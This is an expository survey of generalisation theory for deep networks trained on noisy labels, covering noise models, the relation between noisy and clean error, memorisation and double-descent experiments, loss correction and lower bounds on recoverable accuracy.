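# Generalisation bounds for deep networks trained on noisy labels

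## Noisy labels, clean error and what a generalisation bound promises

A deep neural network is a function made of many layers of simple operations. Adjustable numbers called parameters, often millions of them, determine what it computes. To train a network as a classifier, a practitioner collects examples, each consisting of an input, such as a photograph, and a label naming its class. The practitioner then adjusts the parameters in small steps until the network's outputs agree with the labels. Some of the labels are usually wrong because human annotators or automatic labelling tools made mistakes. Researchers call these errors label noise.

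A generalisation bound is a proved upper limit on how often a trained predictor errs on data outside its training set. Label noise makes these bounds harder to prove and to interpret correctly. A network with enough parameters can fit every training label, including the wrong ones, and may still classify new examples well, so a perfect training score is almost no evidence of how well it generalises. The labels available for testing the network often contain the same mistakes, in which case the measured error differs from the error against the correct labels, which is the quantity of interest.

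### The errors and the gap

The standard theory assumes that examples arrive independently from one fixed probability distribution, which the learner does not know. Each input has a true label, but the learner sees a label that may be corrupted. The noise rate ρ is the probability that a training label is wrong.

Training error is the fraction of training examples on which the prediction differs from the supplied label. Clean error is the probability that the prediction for a new example differs from its true label. Noisy error is the probability that it differs from the new example's label after that label has been corrupted in the same way as the training labels. In *Label Noise*, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) state the problem as achieving a small clean error using only corrupted data.

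Even the best possible predictor may make mistakes. If nine in ten patients with identical scans have a disease, predicting the disease for all of them is the best policy and is wrong one time in ten. The Bayes error is the lowest error any predictor could reach, and a predictor's excess risk is its own error minus the Bayes error. Both can be measured against clean or noisy labels. If the input fully determines the true label, the clean Bayes error is zero, but randomly flipping a fifth of the labels between two classes raises the noisy Bayes error to 20%.

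The generalisation gap is the noisy error minus the training error. The two errors are comparable because both use corrupted labels, so most bounds limit the gap and treat clean error in a separate step.

Some of the theory concerns regression, where labels are real numbers and the error is the average squared difference between prediction and label. Label noise is then a random perturbation of the label. If the perturbation has mean zero and variance σ², independent of the input, the noisy squared error is the clean squared error plus σ². Subtracting σ² from the noisy error gives the excess risk.

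### What "with probability 1−δ" means

Under a typical bound, the noisy error is at most the training error plus some margin, with probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the training set. If many laboratories each drew a fresh training set and trained a network on it, the inequality would fail for at most a fraction δ of them. For the one network a laboratory has, the inequality is either true or false, and δ limits how often the method fails over repeated draws.

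The margin is easy to compute for a classifier chosen before anyone looks at the data. Its mistakes on m independent examples then behave like tosses of a biased coin, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages, gives

noisy error ≤ observed error + √( ln(1/δ) / 2m ).

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05 the margin is 1.2 percentage points.

The premise no longer holds after training. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, attributes the difficulty to using the same sample both to choose the classifier and to evaluate it. Suppose 10,000 people each guess the labels of ten examples by tossing a coin. About ten of them will get every label right. Selecting one of those ten gives a predictor with zero training error and a true error of 50%.

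There are two common remedies. One is to hold back some examples from training and test the network on them, which restores Hoeffding's premise. The other is to prove that training error and true error are simultaneously close for every classifier the procedure could have returned. This is called uniform convergence, and its margin grows with the richness of the class of classifiers. When a network has more parameters than training examples, a margin based on counting parameters typically exceeds 100%. Such a bound is vacuous, meaning that it is true but rules out no possible error rate.

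### Four models of label noise

A theorem about noisy labels needs an assumption about how the labels became wrong. These assumptions differ mainly in what the probability of a wrong label is allowed to depend on.

Under symmetric noise, every label is wrong with the same probability ρ, regardless of the input or its true class, and with K classes each of the K−1 wrong labels is equally likely. For example, a software fault that replaces one digit label in five with a random other digit produces symmetric noise. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) describes another convention, which draws the replacement from all the classes, including the true one, so "20% noise" on ten classes makes only 18% of the labels wrong.

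Under class-dependent noise, the probability of a wrong label can vary with the true class. For example, annotators might label one truck in five as a car but never mislabel a frog. With K classes, a K × K transition matrix describes this noise completely. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that an example of class i receives label j. Every truck is still equally likely to be mislabelled, however clear or blurred the photograph.

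Under instance-dependent noise, the risk of a wrong label may also depend on the individual input. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, produced such noise by degrading images and letting a pool of classifiers label them. A dog photographed at low contrast loses the detail of its fur and snout and looks like a black cat, and a handwritten 4 with thickened strokes closes at the top and can be read as a 9. Real annotators also err mostly on hard cases, so this model is closer to practice than the first two. The noise rate alone describes it poorly. Islam and colleagues found that two popular methods for learning from noisy labels failed on some of their data sets in ways that did not appear with a comparable amount of noise from fallible raters.

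Adversarial noise is the worst case, in which an opponent may corrupt any fraction of the labels up to ρ, choosing which ones and how. Someone sabotaging a spam filter could mark every message that advertises one product as legitimate. Those messages would be a small share of the mail but all of the evidence on that product. *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2019) contrasts this with random flipping and studies a model between the two. In Massart noise, chance selects a fraction ρ of the examples and the opponent controls only those labels. The flip probability may then vary from input to input but never exceeds ρ. *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (2025) calls this more realistic than uniform flipping, even without an adversary, because it lets the noise rate vary somewhat.

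### From noisy error to clean error

For two classes and symmetric noise, a short calculation connects the error one can measure to the error one wants. Take a classifier with clean error c and a new example. With probability 1−ρ the label is intact, and the classifier disagrees with it exactly when the classifier is wrong, which has probability c. With probability ρ the label is flipped. There are only two classes, so the classifier now disagrees with the label exactly when the classifier is right, which has probability 1−c. Adding the cases gives

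noisy error = (1−ρ)c + ρ(1−c) = ρ + (1−2ρ) × clean error.

*Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, Hoza and colleagues, 2024) proves the identity in this way. With ρ = 0.2 and a clean error of 5%, the noisy error is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.23. A classifier that is right on 95% of new cases therefore appears to be wrong on 23% of them when it is scored against corrupted labels.

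As long as ρ is below one half, the factor 1−2ρ is positive and the classifier with the lower noisy error also has the lower clean error. Zhu and colleagues call this property immunity, meaning that a learner can ignore symmetric noise and still aim for the lowest clean error. At ρ = 0.5 the factor is zero and the labels carry no information about the true class. For K classes the same two-case argument gives noisy error = ρ + (1 − ρK/(K−1)) × clean error, so with ten classes the labels keep some information until 90% of them are wrong.

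Rearranging the identity converts a bound on noisy error into one on clean error, by subtracting ρ and then dividing by 1−2ρ. The division magnifies any slack. If a network shows 23% error on 10,000 held-back examples with noisy labels, Hoeffding's margin of 1.2 points limits the noisy error to 24.2% and, at ρ = 0.2, the clean error to about 7%. At ρ = 0.4, every point of slack in the noisy error would become five points in the clean error. The conversion also needs an accurate value of ρ. With a measured noisy error of 23%, the clean error is 7.8% if the true noise rate is 18%, but 1.8% if it is 22%.

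The derivation assumes that flips are independent of the classifier's mistakes, so a label is equally likely to be flipped whether the classifier is right or wrong. Class-dependent noise can break this assumption, because the classifier's mistakes may fall mostly on the class with the most flips. Instance-dependent noise can even reverse the ranking of two classifiers. If annotators label every low-contrast dog a cat, and such dogs make up 20% of the data, a classifier that copies their habit has a noisy error of zero and a clean error of 20%. A classifier that recognises all the dogs has a noisy error of 20% and a clean error of zero. A guarantee on noisy error, however tight, would favour the classifier with the higher clean error.

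### Fitting every label

A network is overparameterised when it has enough parameters to fit any labelling of its training set. Many authors use a simpler test, whether the parameters outnumber the examples. Experiments with randomly assigned labels have shown that networks in common use also meet the stricter definition. Interpolation means fitting every training label exactly, including the wrong ones.

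An interpolating network has zero training error, so its generalisation gap equals its noisy error. Under symmetric noise between two classes, the noisy error is at least ρ when ρ is below one half. The network in the example, with 5% clean error at ρ = 0.2, would have a gap of 23 points if it interpolated, and no valid upper bound on the gap could be smaller than that. A network can therefore have a large gap and still predict clean labels well.

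In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) classify the harm from fitting wrong labels by the limit that a procedure's expected error approaches as the training set grows. Their definitions assume K equally common classes for classification and use squared error for regression.

| Overfitting | Limit of the error, classification | Limit of the error, regression |
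|---|---|---|
| Benign | the Bayes error | the Bayes error |
| Tempered | above the Bayes error, below 1 − 1/K | above the Bayes error, finite |
| Catastrophic | 1 − 1/K, the error of random guessing | infinite |

Curve fitting illustrates benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting. Some smoothing methods are benign because they follow the true curve except for a spike at each noisy point, and the spikes narrow as data accumulate. Joining neighbouring points with straight lines is tempered because the line keeps part of each point's noise. A polynomial of high enough degree to pass through every point is catastrophic because it swings more and more wildly between them.

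The nearest-neighbour rule gives a new input the label of the closest training input. It interpolates because each training input is its own closest neighbour. With enough data, a new input's neighbour almost always shares its true class, but under symmetric noise the neighbour's label is wrong with probability ρ. The clean error therefore approaches ρ, so the rule is tempered. By the identity, the noisy error with two classes approaches 2ρ(1−ρ), or 32% when ρ is 0.2.

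These terms describe how a training procedure behaves as the training set grows, so they do not apply to a single trained network. The tempered category is also wide. With two balanced classes and a Bayes error of zero, it includes limiting errors of both 0.1% and 49%, so a proof that overfitting is tempered is useful in practice only if it also gives a figure for the limiting error.

### Certifying, explaining and predicting

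A generalisation bound that serves one purpose may be useless for another. In the thesis *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan (2021) distinguishes between explaining a network's success, forecasting its performance and designing better training methods. For networks trained on noisy labels, three questions need separate answers.

Certifying an existing network means producing a number that limits its error with stated confidence. Any valid evidence can be used, including data the network never saw. Held-back examples work well, and other certificates are now fairly close to measured error. *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came within 8.0 percentage points of it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. A certificate's usefulness depends on the size of the number and, with noisy labels, on whether it limits the noisy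 or the clean error.

Nagarajan points out that a held-back test, however precise, cannot explain how the training procedure produced the network's success, since it only shows that the network does well on unseen data because it did well on unseen data. Nagarajan proposes that an explanation should use no more information than the learner had, though later in the thesis Nagarajan questions this rule. By this standard, a numerically loose bound can still be valuable if it tracks the real gap, growing as the labels get noisier but not merely because the network has more parameters. Nagarajan considers a bound that gets the effect of training-set size wrong more deeply flawed than one that misses a minor effect of some training setting.

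Many bounds cannot predict a network's success before training because they take the weights of the finished network as their input. *Position* (2025), a paper on the fragility of such measures, notes that they have become known as "post-mortem bounds". *The Mathematical Theory of Double Descent as Shrinkage, not Overfitting* (2025) says that in a complete theory every term, including the training error, must be computable without first running experiments. *Position* also reports on a bound based on the functions a network computes rather than on its final weights. That bound follows the difficulty of the data set and the decline of error with more data, but it cannot capture how the choice of training procedure changes the result. It therefore helps somewhat with prediction but does little to explain how training produces the success.

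Under symmetric noise, the clean error of the nearest-neighbour rule equals ρ in the limit of large samples, so anyone who knows ρ can predict the clean error in advance.

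## Experiments in which networks fit wrong labels

No known formula for a trained deep network is as simple as the one for the nearest-neighbour rule, so the evidence comes from controlled experiments, and any theory has to agree with their results. Researchers corrupt a known share of the labels in a standard data set, train a network until it fits them, and measure its error on new examples.

### Random labels

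In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained standard image classifiers once on true labels and once on random labels, with the same training settings. They used the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and the 1.28 million of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Random labels have no connection with the images, so a network can fit them only by memorising them. The results below are for training without regularisation (the usual measures against overfitting).

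| Network and data | Training labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units, CIFAR-10 | true | 100% | 50.51% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units, CIFAR-10 | random | 99.34% | 10.61% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | true | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

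Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on the true labels, although the team had expected it to fail or slow down substantially. Regularisation did not reliably prevent memorisation. Inception V3 still fitted 91% of the random ImageNet labels when trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training, and weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. However, AlexNet, an older design, failed to fit random CIFAR-10 labels under weight decay.

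Zhang and colleagues also proved that quite small networks can fit any labels. For any n distinct inputs with d coordinates each, some network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights produces the desired labels. The construction uses d weights to project the inputs onto a line at distinct positions x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ. It then places a threshold bⱼ just below each xⱼ and above the previous position. Hidden unit j outputs max(x − bⱼ, 0), which is zero for every input to the left of xⱼ. The output weights can therefore be set in order, each giving its own input the right label without changing the outputs for earlier inputs. For CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 numbers each, this takes 103,072 weights, about a sixteenth of the number in the small Inception network. The proof does not show whether ordinary training would find such weights, but in the experiments training did find weights that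 fit the labels.

Fully random labels are unlike those in real datasets, so the experiments with partly corrupted labels are more relevant here. "Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization" (Zhang et al., 2017) replaced each CIFAR-10 label, with probability p, by a class drawn at random. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every p, and as p increased their test error rose steadily towards 90%, the error rate of random guessing. They evidently learned from the remaining correct labels while also memorising the wrong ones. The result held for several architectures, but the experiments covered only images and randomly generated label errors.

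### Which labels a network fits first

*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) tracked how networks fit wrong labels over the course of training. The experiments randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Accuracy on held-out examples peaked before the network had fitted most of the training set, then fell as it fitted the wrong labels. Correctly labelled examples share patterns, so one change to the weights can improve predictions on many of them at once, while the network has to learn each randomly wrong label separately.

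A second measurement supports this reading. Arpit and colleagues counted the held-out images whose predicted class changed when the pixels were altered too slightly for a person to notice. A high count means the boundaries between classes are intricate and pass close to many images. The count rose sharply once the network moved from fitting the correct labels to fitting the wrong ones. Dropout also slowed the memorisation of random labels, with little loss of accuracy on real data.

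Networks do not always fit correct labels before wrong ones. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found that small networks learning arithmetic fitted wrong labels slightly before correct ones. They computed every update from the whole training set. They argue that when wrong labels are a minority, such an update can reduce the loss more per wrong label than per correct one. Their check on MNIST is weak evidence that the effect matters for images. With 5% of labels wrong, the network matched 10.9% of the wrong labels after one update, which is about what guessing would achieve with ten classes, and 2.9% of the correct ones. After two updates, it matched 6.5% of the wrong labels and 46.3% of the correct ones. Liu and Lu expect the effect to weaken or vanish when each update uses a small batch of examples, as it does for most networks in practice.

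Whether the errors are random probably matters more. Human labelling mistakes, such as those in CIFAR-N (a relabelled version of the CIFAR images), often follow patterns in the images, so a network could learn them as early as the correct labels.

### Larger networks and longer training

Classical statistics predicts that test error first falls and then rises as a model grows, because an overly flexible model fits the noise. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found that test error can then fall again. They trained versions of ResNet18, a common image network, in many widths for 4,000 epochs (passes through the data) on CIFAR-10 with up to 20% of the labels wrong. Test error peaked at about the width where the network could only just fit every training label, then fell as the networks got wider. More label noise raised the peak and moved it towards wider networks.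 With no added noise, test error on CIFAR-10 showed a plateau instead of a peak.

Their informal explanation is that a network at the peak can fit all the labels in roughly one way, and fitting the wrong ones distorts its predictions everywhere. A larger network can fit them in many ways, and training tends to find one in which the wrong labels distort predictions less. Theorists have justified this account for linear models, but not for deep networks.

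Nakkiran and colleagues defined the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples it can fit with almost no error. The peak in test error appears where this number is close to the size of the training set. Longer training raises this number, so test error should also peak during training. With 20% label noise, the test error of a large network did fall, rise and fall again. More data can move a network back towards the peak, and using four times as many examples did not improve some convolutional networks.

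Because of the second descent, a bound that counts parameters can give the wrong trend, rising with width while the error falls. The peak is less general, and it mostly disappears if training stops at the best moment. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that this may be why studies that scale up language models and vision transformers generally do not show it. Nakkiran and colleagues did see it in translation models, but without added label noise. The peak is not specific to deep networks. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) demonstrates it in a linear model and traces it to work done about three decades before deep-learning researchers took it up.

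In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) trained fully connected networks with two, four and six hidden layers on CIFAR-10 with 30% of the labels wrong. The largest network fitted only correct labels for about 100 epochs. It then began to fit the wrong ones, and its test loss, which penalises misplaced confidence as well as errors, rose until about epoch 7,000 before falling again. The two smaller networks fitted the wrong labels about as well but showed no second descent in up to a million epochs, so fitting the noise is not enough to produce one.

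Kubo and colleagues call the final state benign overfitting, but they used only one training set size, which cannot establish that. They also used the loss to identify the second descent, and the loss can fall while the error rate stays the same.

### How error rises with the noise rate

Mallinar and colleagues trained networks to fit all their labels, varying the noise rate and the size of the training set, and plotted clean error against the share of wrong labels. Their main network was a Wide ResNet, trained on CIFAR-10 and on a two-class version that separates animals from vehicles. As the training set grew, the curves approached a straight line with a slope of about one, so clean error rose by about one percentage point for each further percentage point of wrong labels. The nearest-neighbour rule has the same slope in the limit. Under benign overfitting, the whole curve would have fallen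 towards the Bayes error.

A network that fits wrong labels can make mistakes on new data even when the task is simpler than classifying images. In another test, the inputs were random points on a sphere and the true label was always +1, so the network only had to learn a constant. Some of the training labels were flipped to −1. A fully connected network that fitted every label still made mistakes on new points, with training sets of up to 360,000 points.

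Mallinar and colleagues trained networks to distinguish photographs of the house-number digits 0 and 1, and stopped training early. They chose the stopping point by cross-validation, which tests the network on parts of the data left out of training. Clean error approached zero as data were added, even with many wrong labels. When they trained the same architecture until it fitted every label, clean error again rose with the share of wrong labels.

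This is the most direct evidence that interpolating networks overfit in a tempered way, and it covers several image sets and architectures. The conclusion is still extrapolated from finite, moderately sized data sets with randomly flipped labels. The networks were also trained without weight decay or dropout, which made them less accurate than the best networks of their time. Mallinar and colleagues did not determine why the slope should be one or whether some realistic tasks behave differently.

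### A correct rule behind wrong answers

A network can learn more than its answers show. In their arithmetic experiments, Liu and Lu trained networks to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. Half of the 12,769 possible pairs formed the training set. The main networks had one hidden layer of up to 4,097 units. When 80% of the training labels were wrong, a large network could fit them but answered new sums poorly.

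The rule was nevertheless present in the weights. Addition of this kind works like adding angles on a circle divided into 113 steps. Each hidden unit has one weight for every value of the first number a, the second number b and the answer c. In the trained networks the main component of each list of weights was a wave,

cos(2πωa/113 + φₐ), cos(2πωb/113 + φ_b), cos(2πωc/113 + φ_c),

with the same frequency ω in all three and φₐ + φ_b ≈ φ_c. Earlier theorists had derived this pattern as an exact solution for networks whose hidden units square their input. Squaring the sum of the first two waves produces a term that depends on a + b, and the third wave matches that term to the right answer.

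Liu and Lu deleted all but the strongest frequency in each unit. This made accuracy on new sums nearly perfect, even for networks trained with 80% wrong labels. The deleted frequencies retained most of the fit to the wrong labels. A similar filter on a small transformer raised test accuracy from 76.8% to 87.8% and cut agreement with the wrong training labels from 100% to 36.8%.

The filter works because the experimenters knew what form the rule would take, so it can't be applied to tasks such as recognising photographs, for which no formula is known. When they instead selected hidden units by a general measure of importance, accuracy improved much less, which suggests that the rule and the memorised exceptions use the same units.

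For images there is only indirect evidence of such a separation. In *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025) compared small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks by checking whether images that are neighbours in one network's hidden layer are also neighbours in another's. In very wide networks, moderate label noise barely changed the hidden layer but strongly affected the final scores from which the network picks a class. Kubo and colleagues likewise found that the responses to correctly and wrongly labelled images of one class diverged mainly in the later layers. This also happened in their four-layer network, which had no second descent, so separation alone does not restore accuracy.

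### What a useful bound must do

A useful bound must grow with the noise rate. The small Inception network has a generalisation gap of about 14 percentage points after training on true labels and about 90 after training on random ones. A bound that depends only on the architecture, the number of examples and the training settings is the same in both cases, so it must be at least about 90 points. A tighter bound for true labels must also depend on the labels, or on something in the trained network that reflects them.

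A generalisation bound also has to apply to the network actually trained. An early-stopped network and one that has fitted every label can have the same architecture and training set but very different clean error. Similarly, a guarantee for the filtered arithmetic network would not apply to the original, which still gives the wrong answers.

Finally, the bound has to be numerically small, and label noise leaves little room. Suppose that an interpolating network with two classes has a clean error of about ρ, as the slope-one line suggests when error without noise is negligible. Its noisy error is then 2ρ(1−ρ), as for the nearest-neighbour rule, while guessing gives 50%. To rule out guessing, a bound on noisy error may exceed the true value by less than

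½ − 2ρ(1−ρ) = (1−2ρ)²/2.

That is 18 percentage points at a noise rate of 20%, 8 points at 30% and 2 points at 40%. A test on 10,000 held-out examples has a margin of 1.2 points, so it would usually be precise enough even at 40%.

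## What noisy labels permit in principle when the model class is small

A generalisation guarantee is possible even when some labels are wrong. Suppose a learner chooses from a small class of classifiers, such as the linear ones, and has far more training examples than the class could fit with arbitrary labels. Uniform convergence then keeps training error close to the expected error on noisy labels, which must still be related to the error on clean labels. The learner can either correct the training objective for the noise or ignore the noise and accept some loss of accuracy.

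### Correcting the loss

Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly a prediction t disagrees with a label y. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed how to alter any bounded loss ℓ so that noisy labels give the right value on average. They assumed two classes, +1 and −1, and class-dependent noise that flips positive labels with probability ρ₊ and negative labels with probability ρ₋. The learner knows both rates, which sum to less than one. The corrected loss is

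ℓ̃(t, +1) = [ (1−ρ₋) ℓ(t, +1) − ρ₊ ℓ(t, −1) ] / (1−ρ₊−ρ₋)

ℓ̃(t, −1) = [ (1−ρ₊) ℓ(t, −1) − ρ₋ ℓ(t, +1) ] / (1−ρ₊−ρ₋).

When an example's true label is +1, the learner sees +1 with probability 1−ρ₊ and −1 with probability ρ₊. Weighting the two lines by these probabilities and adding them cancels the terms in ℓ(t, −1). The coefficient of ℓ(t, +1) becomes [(1−ρ₊)(1−ρ₋) − ρ₊ρ₋] / (1−ρ₊−ρ₋), which equals 1. The average over the noise is therefore ℓ(t, +1), the loss on the true label. The same steps work for a true label of −1.

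Correcting the loss for label noise increases its variance. If 20% of the labels in each class are flipped and the loss counts mistakes, a prediction has a corrected loss of −1/3 when it agrees with the noisy label and 4/3 when it disagrees. A correct prediction still averages 0.8 × (−1/3) + 0.2 × 4/3 = 0, as it should, but individual losses now span 5/3 instead of 1. The margin in Hoeffding's bound grows in proportion to this span, so the same precision takes about 2.8 times as many examples, or 25 times as many if 40% of labels are flipped.

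*Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) points out that under symmetric noise this corrected loss is only a rescaled and shifted count of mistakes, so minimising it selects the same classifier as ignoring the noise. The correction matters when the flip rates differ. Suppose annotators label 40% of trucks as cars but never the reverse, and that 70% of blurred photographs of a certain kind show trucks. Only 42% of those photographs are labelled "truck", so a learner that ignores the noise will answer "car". By a formula of Natarajan and colleagues, it will answer "truck" only where the true probability of a truck exceeds 83%. They also give a simpler remedy, which is to weight the mistakes. In this example, giving mistakes a weight of 0.7 on examples labelled "truck" and 0.3 on those labelled "car" moves the threshold back to 50%.

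Their guarantee for the classifier that minimises the corrected training loss has the form

clean loss ≤ lowest clean loss in the class + 8L𝓡/(1−ρ₊−ρ₋) + sampling term.

L is the steepest rate at which the original loss changes with the prediction, and the sampling term shrinks like 1/√n for n examples. 𝓡 is the Rademacher complexity of the class. To compute it, one assigns every training input a random sign, finds the function in the class that best matches the signs, and averages the quality of the match. *Loss factorization, weakly supervised learning and label noise robustness* (2016) notes that label noise leaves 𝓡 unchanged, because this calculation never uses the real labels. As data accumulate, 𝓡 falls towards zero for a small class but not for a network that can fit random signs. Noise therefore loosens the bound for a small class by only a constant factor.

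Correction can also go wrong when the model being trained is flexible. The corrected loss is right on average only for predictions made without seeing the noisy labels. An interpolating network fits all of those labels, so when 20% are flipped, its average corrected loss gives an estimated clean error of −1/3, whatever its real clean error. With an unbounded loss, such as the logistic loss commonly used for classification, training can lower the total without limit by making the network more confident in every label, including the wrong ones. *Unbiased Risk Estimators Can Mislead* (2020) links such negative values to overfitting in several related problems.

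### Estimating the flip rates

In practice, researchers rarely know the flip rates and may be unable to infer them from noisy labels alone. Suppose 80% of the labels are positive for one kind of image and 20% for another. These figures could result from random flips of 20% if every image had a definite class, or from perfect labelling of ambiguous images. More data of the same kind would not distinguish the two explanations.

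The flip rates can be estimated from noisy data under an extra assumption. One such assumption is that the data contain anchor points, which are inputs whose true class is certain. At an input that is certainly negative, every positive label is an error, so the share of positive labels there equals ρ₋. *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (2014) therefore estimates ρ₋ as the smallest probability that a fitted model gives to the positive label at any training input, and estimates the other flip rate in the same way from the negative label. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) uses a related condition called mutual irreducibility, under which neither class's input distribution is a mixture of the other's and some third distribution. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) avoids estimating the rates but still assumes that they sum to less than one.

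*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) applied loss correction to deep networks by first estimating the flip rates, then training with the corrected loss. The estimate has to come from a model that has not fitted the noise. A network that has memorised its training labels gives nearly every one a probability close to one and the alternatives a probability close to zero. The smallest probability, and therefore the estimated flip rate, is then close to zero.

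### Relative signal strength

Loss correction assumes that all examples of a class have the same flip rate, which human annotators' errors do not satisfy. Zhu and colleagues allow the noise to depend on the input in any way and ask how much the noisy labels still reveal about the best prediction. For an input x, let η_j be the probability that its true class is j, and η̃_j the probability that its noisy label is j. The relative signal strength at x is

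M(x) = the minimum over classes j of (max η̃ − η̃_j) / (max η − η_j),

where 0/0 counts as infinite. The numerator is the lead of the most common noisy label over label j, and the denominator is the lead of the most likely true class over class j.

Suppose an image certainly belongs to the second of three classes, so η = (0, 1, 0), and its noisy label has probabilities (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). The second label leads the first by 0.3 and the third by 0.5, while both true leads are 1. The signal strength is the smaller ratio of noisy lead to true lead, which is 0.3. If annotators chose the first label more often than the second, the signal strength would be zero, because the most likely noisy label would be the wrong class. Symmetric noise between two classes multiplies every lead by 1−2ρ, so the signal strength is 0.6 everywhere at ρ = 0.2.

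A classifier's excess risk adds up the leads it gives away by not choosing the most likely class. Where the signal strength exceeds κ, each true lead is at most 1/κ times the noisy one. Elsewhere the loss is at most 1 per input. If such weak-signal inputs make up a fraction ε of the data, then for any classifier

clean excess risk ≤ ε + (noisy excess risk)/κ.

With ε = 4%, κ = 0.6 and a noisy excess risk of 3%, the clean excess risk is at most 9%.

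Noise-ignorant training means choosing the classifier in a class that makes the fewest mistakes on the noisy training labels, as if they were correct. Standard theory limits its noisy excess risk, and Zhu and colleagues obtain

expected clean excess risk ≤ ε + Õ( (1/κ) √(V/n) ),

where Õ hides constants and logarithms. V is the Natarajan dimension, the largest number of inputs for which one can name two candidate labels each and find a classifier in the class for every combination of choices. With two classes it is the better-known VC dimension. The theorem also assumes that the class contains the best possible predictor of the noisy labels.

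They also prove that no learning method can guarantee less than

((K−1)/K) ε + Ω( (1/κ) √(1/n) )

over all problems with the same ε and κ, where Ω hides a constant. The two results agree closely on the ε term and on how error falls with n, but not on its size. In the detailed versions, the main constant is 16 in the upper bound and about 0.0009 in the lower one.

### What no method can recover

The ε term remains however much data the learner has. To prove this, Zhu and colleagues imagine a group of inputs, a fraction ε of the data, that annotators always give label 1. The group's true class could be any of the K classes. All K possibilities produce the same noisy data, so a learner can do no better than guess, and averaged over the possibilities it is wrong on (K−1)/K of the group.

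*Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) gives a similar construction with only three inputs. Input a is always positive and input c is always negative, so both classes have anchor points. In one world, input b is positive with probability 62.5% and annotators flip a fifth of its positive labels. In the other, b is positive with probability 37.5% and annotators flip a fifth of its negative labels. Both worlds give b a positive label exactly half the time, but the best prediction for b is positive in the first and negative in the second. The anchor points do not help, because the flip rate at b cannot be inferred from the flip rates at a and c.

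Let s be an upper bound on the sum of the two flip rates at any input. Im and Grigas show that noise-ignorant training has a clean error at most 3s above the best in its class, plus a term that vanishes with more data. They also show that every method has an excess risk of at least s/16 on some problem. Both bounds scale with the amount of noise, but the upper bound does not distinguish harmless from harmful noise. For symmetric noise with ρ = 0.2, s is 0.4 and the upper bound is 120 percentage points, which is vacuous. Relative signal strength gives ε = 0 for the same problem, which correctly implies that the harm disappears with enough data.

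Im and Grigas conclude that without further assumptions no more sophisticated method is needed. This is compatible with the case for loss correction, which relies on further assumptions. The lower bounds cover every kind of noise with a given strength, including kinds that no one could detect. A learner who knows that the noise depends only on the class, and knows the flip rates, can rule out those undetectable kinds. In the truck example, noise-ignorant training would keep answering "car" for the blurred photographs however many it saw, while the corrected loss would lead to the right answer.

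Zhu and colleagues also determine when ε is zero. If the input fully determines the true class, ε is zero when the correct label is the most common one for each input. To check the 90% limit for ten classes with evenly spread errors, they trained a small network on MNIST for ten epochs. Its clean accuracy was 96.6% with 70% of the labels wrong, 84.9% with 85% wrong, and 9.1% with 90% wrong. If inputs can be ambiguous, noise is harmless for every data distribution only if it spreads its errors evenly over the wrong classes, although its rate may vary from input to input.

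### The size of the capacity term

The second term of the upper bound, (1/κ)√(V/n), depends on the capacity V of the model class. This example uses binary labels, 50,000 examples and symmetric noise with ρ = 0.2, so that κ = 0.6, and ignores constants and logarithms. A linear classifier on 768 features has V = 769, so the term is √(769/50,000)/0.6, or about 0.21. For a network with V of ten million, the term is about 24, even though excess risk cannot exceed 1.

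Even the figure for the linear classifier is optimistic. Including the constants and logarithms from Zhu and colleagues' proof raises it to about 8, and reducing it to 0.1 would take roughly 600 million examples. The theorem shows how error scales with the noise and the sample size, but it does not guarantee the accuracy of a classifier trained on a data set of ordinary size.

An interpolating network makes no mistakes on the noisy training labels, so it meets the definition of noise-ignorant training. But a class that can fit any labelling of the n training inputs has V of at least n, so the capacity term is at least 1/κ before constants are included. Finer measures of capacity cannot solve this problem for networks that fit random labels.

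### A linear classifier on fixed features

One way to keep V small is to train only the last layer. Zhu and colleagues used the internal responses of networks pretrained without the noisy labels as image features, then fitted a linear classifier to the noisy labels by ordinary logistic regression. They tested this on CIFAR-N, which provides human labels for CIFAR-10 and for CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. In the worst set of CIFAR-10 labels, 40% are wrong. The table gives accuracy on correctly labelled test images.

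| Features | CIFAR-10, correct training labels | CIFAR-10, worst human labels | CIFAR-100, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 41.4% | 38.4% | 16.6% |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels | 90.2% | 85.3% | 62.9% |
| ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR images without labels | 92.5% | 87.8% | 58.0% |
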